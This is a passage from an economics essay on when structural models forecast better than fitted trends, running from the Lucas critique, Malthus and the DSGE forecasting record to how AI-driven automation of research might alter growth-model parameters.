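| Welfare, as an equivalent rise in consumption | +3.10 to +3.18% | +5.81% |

The model underestimated the fall in employment by about two fifths and the gain in welfare by almost half. Its ranges were narrow because they accounted only for imprecision in the estimates, and none contained the true effect. The least productive workers left first, which the model could not represent. It also missed the insurance value of transfers, which let poor households save less against bad luck.

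The errors were large enough to change which policy looked best. The model ranked a cut in labour taxes first among five alternatives, when higher transfers were actually best. It did much better on a rise in the capital tax, which left employment almost unchanged and so did not alter the mix of workers. The parameters also became much more stable when Chang and colleagues let people choose their hours freely instead of working all or nothing. The size of the error thus depends on whether a change affects the differences that the model averages away.

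Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi ran a similar experiment on monetary policy. They simulated an economy in which firms pay a cost whenever they change a price, then fitted a model that uses Calvo's assumption that each firm has a fixed chance of being able to change its price in any period. Chang and colleagues report that some of the supposedly deep parameters shifted when policy changed, but the wrong model still led to good policies.

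One remedy is to allow for changes in the parameters. When Chang and colleagues let four of them shift randomly, the central predictions hardly changed, but the prediction ranges widened enough to include the true effects on output and consumption. For a real forecast, an economist has to guess how large the shifts might be, and data from a single policy are little use for estimating that.

### Malthus and the missing mechanism

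The best-known failure of a structural forecast is much older than DSGE models. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, while the food supply could at best grow by the same fixed amount every 25 years. Starting from 7 million people in Britain with enough to eat, he calculated that a century of such growth would produce 112 million people and food for 35 million. He expected hunger, disease and delayed marriage to keep the population below 112 million and to keep most people poor.

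This was a mechanism and not a fitted curve. It has two parts, which we can write in modern form with invented numbers. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last:

income per person = A / L^(1/3)

where A is technology and L is population. An eightfold rise in population halves income per person. Population in turn responds to income:

population growth = 2 percent × (income per person − 1)

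where an income of 1 is just enough to keep population constant.

If technology improves by 0.1 percent a year, population growth settles at 0.3 percent, which cancels the improvement, so income per person stays at 1.15 however long the progress continues. The model fits much of what historians know about Europe before 1800. After the Black Death killed a large part of England's population in the 1340s, for instance, the survivors' wages eventually rose well above their earlier level, then fell back as the population recovered.

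In the century after the essay, however, technology and family size changed. The census of 1901 counted 37 million people in Great Britain, slightly more than the 35 million Malthus thought the land could feed. Yet income per person had more than doubled. Steamships and railways brought in food from abroad, and industry produced goods to pay for it. From the 1870s, families also had fewer children even as they became richer. British women had about five children each at that time and about two by the 1930s.

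We can put these changes into the model one at a time. If technology improves by 1 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, and people respond to income as before, population growth rises to 3 percent and income per person rises to 2.5 and stops growing. If population then grows by 0.5 percent a year whatever people earn, income per person grows by about 0.83 percent a year and doubles every 83 years. The equation for land is the same in both cases. Lasting growth comes from replacing the equation for population, which Malthus thought reflected human nature.

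Malthus's forecast would have been wrong even with better estimates of his constants, because his model lacked a reason for parents to want fewer children as they grew richer, such as the cost of schooling or the falling value of child labour. He had little evidence of such a link when he wrote. A trend fitted to English incomes in the 1700s would have predicted some growth, but it would also have missed most of the later growth. People remember Malthus because he was wrong, so his case is weak evidence of how often such models fail.

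### Would a DSGE model have helped in the 1970s?

The 1970s allow a more direct comparison, because governments then relied on fitted Phillips curves, Lucas's main example of a relationship that would fail. In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Hurtado asked whether a DSGE model would have served them better. He used one by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, similar to those many central banks now use. He estimated it on US data from 1948 to 1967, then added one year of data at a time, as a central bank would.

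With data up to 1967, the model implied that a cut in interest rates would raise output by about 2.5 percent for each percentage point of extra inflation, on average over three years. By 1973, after the Federal Reserve had loosened policy, the estimate had fallen to 1.4 percent, which meant that a 2.5 percent gain in output would come with about 1.8 points of extra inflation instead of one. The fitted Phillips curve deteriorated in much the same way between 1969 and 1975.

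Nearly all of the change came from four parameters. One is the stickiness of wages, but the other three describe households' preferences, including how readily people work more when wages rise. When Hurtado estimated the model on successive 20-year periods, even the share of capital in production ranged from 0.14 to 0.24.

Unlike the old Phillips curve, the DSGE model rules out by construction a permanent gain in output from higher inflation. This is one important advantage, because expecting such a gain was the mistake Lucas most wanted governments to avoid. Hurtado doubts that the model would have changed policy much, since the economist Paul Samuelson attributed the expansion of the early 1970s to the short-term aim of re-electing President Nixon, but a government that planned further ahead would have benefited from it.

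Hurtado does not show that the policy change caused the parameters to shift. Much else happened in those years, and estimates from only two decades of data can also shift by chance. He considers statistical significance of little interest here, because a policymaker would use the latest estimate either way. Significance matters more for judging the method, since even a model with the right equations would give unstable estimates in a small enough sample. His results are therefore better evidence that a DSGE model would have given unreliable numbers than that its equations were wrong.

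### The forecasting record

If structural models described the economy much better than fitted ones, we might expect them to forecast better too. According to Edge and Gürkaynak, early studies consistently found that central banks' DSGE models forecast about as well as statistical models and official forecasters, and sometimes better.

But the comparison was easy to do well in. *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010) found that a standard DSGE model forecast inflation and GDP growth very poorly, and statistical models and expert judgment did equally poorly. The data come from the Great Moderation, when there was little to predict. When a central bank controls inflation well, inflation departs from its target only at random, and no model can forecast those departures. A wrong model may also imply that inflation will be unpredictable under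 such a policy, so Edge and Gürkaynak argue that forecasting success in such a calm period is a bad way to choose between models.

Less calm periods have since been a harder test. *Improving Macroeconomic Model Validity and Forecasting Performance with Pooled Country Data* (Fen and Undavia, 2022) compares forecasts of US GDP growth from late 2008 to early 2020, a period that begins with the collapse after Lehman Brothers failed. The simplest model predicts growth from its own last two values. The table gives the root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of the forecast errors and gives extra weight to large errors.

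| Forecast | One quarter ahead | Three quarters ahead | Five quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two values of growth, US data | 2.53 | 3.03 | 3.13 |
| Last two values of growth, data from 50 countries | 2.57 | 2.67 | 2.72 |
| Smets and Wouters's DSGE model, US data | 2.79 | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| Median professional forecaster | 1.86 | 2.36 | 2.65 |

With US data alone, the simple model did better one quarter ahead and the DSGE model did better at longer horizons, as we would expect if economic theory helps to predict where growth will settle. But when Fen and Undavia estimated the simple model on data from 50 countries, its errors five quarters ahead were almost identical to the DSGE model's, so at that horizon the data from other countries helped about as much as the theory did.

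Fen and Undavia also estimated the DSGE model on data from several countries, which reduced its errors by 24 percent, against 12 percent for the simple models. If the DSGE model's parameters were deep, foreign data should have helped it less than it helped the simple models, which have no theory for applying them to another country. They conclude that the DSGE model was no more robust than the simple models to a change of country or policy. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the version of the DSGE model estimated on US data alone was unusually poor and had more room to improve.

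The pandemic was a larger shock. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have reported forecasts from a DSGE model to the Fed's interest rate committee since 2011, so nobody could adjust them with hindsight. Del Negro, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The New York Fed DSGE Model*, found these forecasts about as accurate as private ones before Covid, but somewhat worse afterwards. Sbordone (2024) notes that the economy became much harder to forecast, and that the model's builders had to add temporary shocks to represent the pandemic. Private forecasters could adjust as soon as they read about lockdowns, but the model could not account for lockdowns until its builders changed it.

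All these contests concern short-run changes in output, while growth forecasts for the 2040s depend on different equations. Still, the results remove one argument for structural models, that their better forecasts show they have found the economy's real mechanisms.

### New rules in simulated economies

In a simulated economy, researchers can change one policy rule and hold everything else fixed, which seldom happens in a real one. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing how well black-box models predict an economy after its policy changes. These models, mostly neural networks, use no economic theory and learn from examples how the economy moves from one quarter to the next. Xu generated the examples from DSGE models, trained the black-box models under one policy rule and tested them under another.

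The networks predicted well under the old rule, with errors between 0.004 and 0.08, where 1 is roughly a variable's normal variation. Xu then trained the same networks on the same number of examples, but drawn from a range of policies and shocks. The table shows the errors under the new rule for a simple neural network and a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

| New rule | Simple network, old rule only | Simple network, varied rules | Transformer, old rule only | Transformer, varied rules |
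|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher, more persistent government spending | 1.18 | 0.06 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefits | 3.35 | 0.04 | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 12.90 | 0.10 | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Central bank responds more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Central banks also respond to the exchange rate | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The first three rules move the economy into conditions absent from the networks' training data. Cheaper entry, for instance, raises the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4 in the model's units. Networks trained on the old rule made very large errors in these conditions, and training on varied examples removed nearly all of them. The last two rules keep the economy closer to its usual path. Networks trained on the old rule already predicted well there, and more varied training brought little or no gain.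 This agrees with Rudebusch's finding that fitted equations can still work after a modest change in monetary policy.

A structural model helped here because it could produce examples of policies that nobody had tried. Applying economic theory directly was less successful. Xu also tested a DSGE model with the right equations, but solved using a linear approximation around normal conditions. Under shocks five times the usual size, its error was 0.80, compared with 0.37 for the simple network trained on ordinary data. Hulten's rule has the same weakness when AI's cost savings are large. Penalising a network for violating the economy's accounting and market conditions did not help either, because the network already satisfied them in normal times and they do not determine how people plan for the future.

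The benchmark favors structural models because a DSGE model generates both the test data and the training examples. The model's equations are therefore correct by assumption, and neither a moving constant nor a missing mechanism can spoil the result. The new policy rules also fall within the range covered by the varied training set, so the networks were not tested on an unfamiliar kind of policy. Xu warns that if the real economy differs from the model, the artificial examples can lead to confident but wrong forecasts, and accepts that varied examples from a source without economic theory might work as well. Nobody has yet run that comparison on the benchmark.

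## Which parts of a growth model AI could alter

The worked example assumed that machines made research effort grow faster and changed nothing else. With the exponents that described human researchers, a 55-fold rise in effort over ten years raised productivity to 2.52 times its starting level. Automation could change those exponents, as well as how easily one task or input replaces another and how long firms take to adopt new technology. A large enough change would make the model's forecast less accurate than extrapolating the old trend.

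### Machines that duplicate one another's work

The research exponent, λ, is below 1 when some extra research effort goes to waste, as when two laboratories unknowingly run the same experiment.

Human researchers rarely all try the same approach, because they differ in training and opinions. A million copies of one AI system might all try the same approach, which would lower λ. But the copies could also share every result immediately and divide the work between them, which would raise it. Coey thinks AI will probably raise λ, because it could help scientists direct their research and search through hypotheses more efficiently.

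Suppose λ falls from 1 to 0.3 on the day machines take over, while β stays at 2 and research effort grows by 40 percent a year as before. Suppose also that growth does not jump or drop on the first day, so it still starts at 2 percent. Since 0.3 × 40 percent is 12 percent, the earlier steps now give

A² = 1 + (0.04/0.12) × (e^(0.12t) − 1)

After ten years, e^1.2 is 3.320, so A² is 1.773 and productivity is 1.33 times its starting level. The old trend gives 1.22, which is 8 percent too low. The unrevised model gives 2.52, which is 89 percent too high. Better estimates from past data would not have helped the modeller, because λ was 1 until the change.

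The trend can win after a much smaller fall in λ. Comparing the forecasts in logarithms treats half the true level as an error of the same size as twice the true level. The two forecasts are then equally wrong when productivity reaches √(1.221 × 2.522), or 1.755. The λ that produces this solves

1 + (0.1/λ) × (e^(4λ) − 1) = 1.755²

The left-hand side is 3.03 when λ is 0.67 and 3.09 when it is 0.68, compared with 3.08 on the right-hand side, so the trend is closer if λ is below about 0.68. At 0.68, doubling research effort still raises growth by 60 percent. Using ordinary differences instead of logarithms raises the threshold to about 0.74.

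The break-even value of λ also depends on the horizon, and is about 0.63 over 20 years and 0.55 in the long run. Long-run growth settles at 20λ percent a year, so a λ of 0.55 gives 11 percent, halfway between the two forecasts of 2 and 20 percent.

When research effort and progress both grow steadily, economists can estimate only the ratio λ/β from the data. To detect a change in λ itself, they need a sudden jump in research effort, because the immediate effect on progress depends on λ alone, before rising productivity makes ideas harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions a possible case, OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. To estimate λ from this case, outsiders would also need to know how much total research effort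 rose and how much faster progress became.

### Whether ideas keep getting harder to find

The difficulty exponent, β, summarises several reasons why growth becomes harder to sustain. Researchers tend to solve the easy problems first, and their successors have more to learn before they can add anything new. Coey suggests that AI will help scientists find, combine and build on earlier work, which would ease the second problem and lower β.

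AI could also use up the easy improvements quickly, so that progress speeds up and then stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A model with a constant β would not predict the stall. Suppose training an AI model involves two processes that each take half of the computing power. If AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one but cannot improve the other, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Similarly, a program that already runs at 50 percent of the maximum possible efficiency can at most double its speed.

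With λ back at 1 and growth again starting at 2 percent, a β of 4 gives productivity of 1.85 after ten years. The trend forecast is closer to the outcome than the unrevised model's forecast only if β rises above about 4.6. If β falls to 1, productivity reaches 3.68, so the unrevised model's forecast is too low and the trend forecast is even lower. Uncertainty about the constants is therefore a reason to prefer the trend only if they are likely to change in ways that slow growth.

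A laboratory could measure β by holding its research effort constant, because growth would then fall by about β percent for every 1 percent rise in productivity. AI companies are unlikely to try this while they compete to expand. Cunningham and colleagues instead compare growth rates, using estimates that the efficiency of AI training methods and the research inputs behind it both tripled each year, which gives a λ/β of 1. For the whole US economy, Erdil and Besiroglu use a ratio of about 0.32. If AI shifted research towards fields with high ratios, the national ratio could rise even if no field's ratio changed.

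Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that any of these responses stay constant. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, raised research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive after the company's models had gained 16 points. That is about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues consider even this too high. But they think the response is growing, so a forecaster who fixed it at today's value could wrongly rule out a later acceleration.

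### More code than people can check

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, partly because automation has not yet caused explosive growth. Firms might raise the elasticity by redesigning products and jobs around whatever AI makes cheap. Coey adds that machines may help people do the tasks that hold back output, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model machines can only replace people within a task.

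Software is a good place to look for such bottlenecks because developers adopted AI early and record each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from a year earlier and compared how their output changed. With all the tools combined, commits (saved batches of code changes) rose by 180 percent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 percent, and releases of finished software by only 30 percent.

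They explain the pattern with a model in which people have to check and assemble the output of each stage before it reaches the next. If output at one stage rises by a factor G, output at the next rises by

[0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the weight on work from the previous stage, and the exponents correspond to an elasticity of 0.25. Demirer and colleagues chose both values to fit the effects of autocomplete, an early tool that suggests code as the developer types. The table compares the effects of autocomplete with those of later AI agents that write code under a developer's supervision. The last column starts from the agents' effect on lines of code and applies the formula at each stage.

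| Output | Autocomplete, measured | Supervised agents, measured | Supervised agents, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +58% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +32% |
| Changes submitted for review | +11% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +9% |

According to the formula, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 percent. Supervised agents raised them by more than twice as much, because they also helped with later stages of the work. The elasticity may well have stayed the same while the set of tasks that machines could do grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes this distinction for research. More efficient AI does more research with the same chips, while more capable AI shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

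The results are good evidence that writing more code does not produce proportionately more software. Demirer and colleagues infer the human bottleneck from how the gains shrink, but Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, observed it more directly in data from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes.

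The gap between 180 and 30 percent is less reliable as a measure of how severe the bottleneck is. Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and they may do so when they have more work. After adopting Docker, a tool without AI, they made 23 percent more commits in the long run, which could be a real benefit of Docker or a result of that timing. Releases also lag behind coding, and the main estimates stop 30 weeks after adoption. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use.

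The results also do not show how long the bottleneck will last. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the researchers expect better AI to address it. Customer use may then become another limit. Before coding agents became widespread, 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month; by April 2026, about 100,000 did. Yet total use of each month's new apps did not rise, either on iPhones or in the two other stores for which Demirer and colleagues had usage data. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may have had trouble finding them.

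Spending data would show whether the elasticity had changed for the whole economy. If AI made many tasks much cheaper and their share of spending rose instead of falling, the low values that growth modellers now use would be wrong.

### Researchers who need computing power

The elasticity of substitution between AI researchers and the computing power they use for experiments measures how far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. It may be high if researchers can learn what they need from small, well-designed experiments, and close to zero if every idea has to be tested at full scale. Automation could raise it if AI became better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

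Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies increase computing power per employee by proportionally more than relative prices change, computing power and researchers are good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58.

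But larger AI models also need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Both estimates come from only 27 annual observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that each company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. A different constant ratio would not affect the estimates, but if the ratio changed over time, both could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

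Suppose that research effort in the ten-year example depends equally on researchers and computing power. Before automation, both grew by 4 percent a year, so effort grew by 4 percent whatever the elasticity of substitution between them, and the elasticity can't be estimated from past data. Machines then make the number of researchers grow by 40 percent a year, while computing power for experiments still grows by 4 percent. The exponents stay at λ = 1 and β = 2.

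| Elasticity between researchers and computing power | Rise in research effort after ten years | Productivity after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9-fold | 1.35 |
| 1 | 9.0-fold | 1.57 |
| 2 | 18.5-fold | 1.79 |
| Unrevised model, without this limit | 54.6-fold | 2.52 |

The trend's 1.22 is closer than the unrevised model's forecast in the first two rows, and the model's is slightly closer in the third. A forecaster who has the right λ and β but leaves out computing power could therefore still do worse than the trend.

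Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. The answers would help to estimate how important each input is, but not the elasticity. If the inputs were equally important, doubling only the researchers would raise effort by 33 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46 percent with an elasticity of 2, and managers can hardly guess that precisely. A hundredfold increase in researchers would raise effort 2-fold with the lower elasticity and 30-fold with the higher one. Companies cannot hire a hundred times as many people for an experiment, but they could run a hundred times as many AI researchers on a few projects. Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI labour in this kind of test because it is cheaper.

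### From invention to use

An adoption lag is the time a new technology takes to affect output. Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase they adapt from Milton Friedman's description of monetary policy. Lee (2026), in *Position*, attributes the gap between AI's capabilities and firms' use of it to costs, missing data, internal rules, managers' beliefs and workers' acceptance.

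A constant lag does not affect growth as long as growth is steady. An economy that uses five-year-old technology grows by 2 percent a year if technology was growing by 2 percent a year five years ago. The length of the lag matters when growth changes.

Suppose that firms in the original example use ideas five years after researchers produce them, while research itself benefits at once. Over the ten years after automation, firms move from the technology of five years before the change to that of five years after it. Their productivity rises by a factor of 1.105 × 1.280, or 1.41, which is again closer to the trend than to the model's 2.52. With a two-year lag, the factor is 1.91, which is closer to the model's. If AI shortened the lag from five years to two during the decade, the factor would be 2.02, because firms would also catch up on three years of ideas.

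AI could shorten lags by rewriting a firm's software or training its staff, but it might lengthen them if firms had to reorganise more thoroughly than they did for earlier technologies. The evidence so far is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Among programmers, by contrast, one AI tool, Claude Code, accounted for more than 5 percent of all public commits on GitHub a year after its release in early 2025.

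Economists could detect a shorter lag by recording when AI first does a task reliably, when half of firms use it for that task, and when those firms' output rises. The adoption date alone is not enough, because firms can adopt a tool quickly but take years to benefit from it.

### What a fitted trend assumes without stating it

All these constants come from an economy in which people did the research, so critics can doubt that a structural forecast is better founded than an extrapolated trend. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that calibrating growth models on historical data is often "little more than an exercise in curve fitting". He adds that economists still disagree about which model explains why some countries are richer than others.

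Hammond particularly doubts Erdil and Besiroglu's value of 0.32 for the return to research. He expects the return to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. Their case for explosive growth can still hold if the return falls somewhat. With a return of 0.32, growth accelerates without limit if doubling all machines and AI workers, without any new ideas, would raise output by more than about 60 percent. That threshold rises to about 87 percent with a return of 0.1 and to 100 percent with a return of zero.

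The objection is partly right. Erdil and colleagues say that estimating equations for producing ideas is "riddled with difficulties". But a calibrated model makes predictions that a fitted curve does not, and these can reveal where the model is wrong. Demirer and colleagues' formula failed for AI agents mostly at the stages where agents had begun to do the work themselves. A trend fitted to software releases would have shown only that releases had increased.

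Hammond's own forecast also extends a fitted curve. He adopts Philippon's finding that productivity rises by a constant amount each year, and expects AI to increase that amount. He thinks growth could speed up dramatically but doubts that it could stay at 30 percent a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They admit that they are applying the models outside observed conditions. This is a good reason to give a wide range of forecasts, but it does not show that the models' forecasts are too high.

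Lee's objection goes beyond the values of the constants. Economists' estimates describe the tasks and occupations they have observed, and extrapolating from them is especially hard when the set of tasks changes. Suppose automated laboratories produce thousands of discoveries a day and someone has to decide which to test on patients. Economists could not infer from past values of λ how much of that work people would have to do. Lee notes that machine learning methods also depend on observed data. Researchers can use language models to simulate workers and firms in an economy that does not yet exist, but the results may reflect the models' biases.

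Defenders of structural models can reply that a fitted trend depends on the same quantities. In the worked example, the 2 percent trend equals λn/β, where n is the growth rate of research effort. When automation raises n from 4 to 40 percent, growth stays at 2 percent only if λ/β falls to a tenth of its old value, for example if λ falls from 1 to 0.1 while β stays at 2. A forecaster who extends the trend through automation therefore assumes, usually without saying so, that λ/β will fall by exactly enough to offset the rise in n.

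The reply shows that the trend forecast also depends on assumptions, but this does not make the structural forecast more accurate. When λ falls to 0.3, the trend's implicit value of 0.1 is wrong, but it produces a smaller error than the structural model's explicit value of 1.

An explicit assumption helps most when the forecaster varies it. Suppose someone thinks λ will end up between 0.3 and 1, with β still at 2. The middle value, 0.65, gives productivity of 1.71 after ten years. If λ is anywhere in that range, this forecast is wrong by a factor of at most 1.5, while the trend could be wrong by a factor of 2.1 and the unrevised model by 1.9. But the range is a judgement, and the possible errors would be much larger if λ could fall to 0.1 or β to 1. No data from an economy with automated research can yet rule out either.

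Partly automated fields can provide some evidence before then. Software development and AI research are the furthest along, and METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast concerns AI research. Computers can often check the results in both fields. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI progress could accelerate on such tasks but be slower on the rest of the economy's work. A λ measured in an AI company would therefore predict progress in AI models better than progress in medicine or construction.
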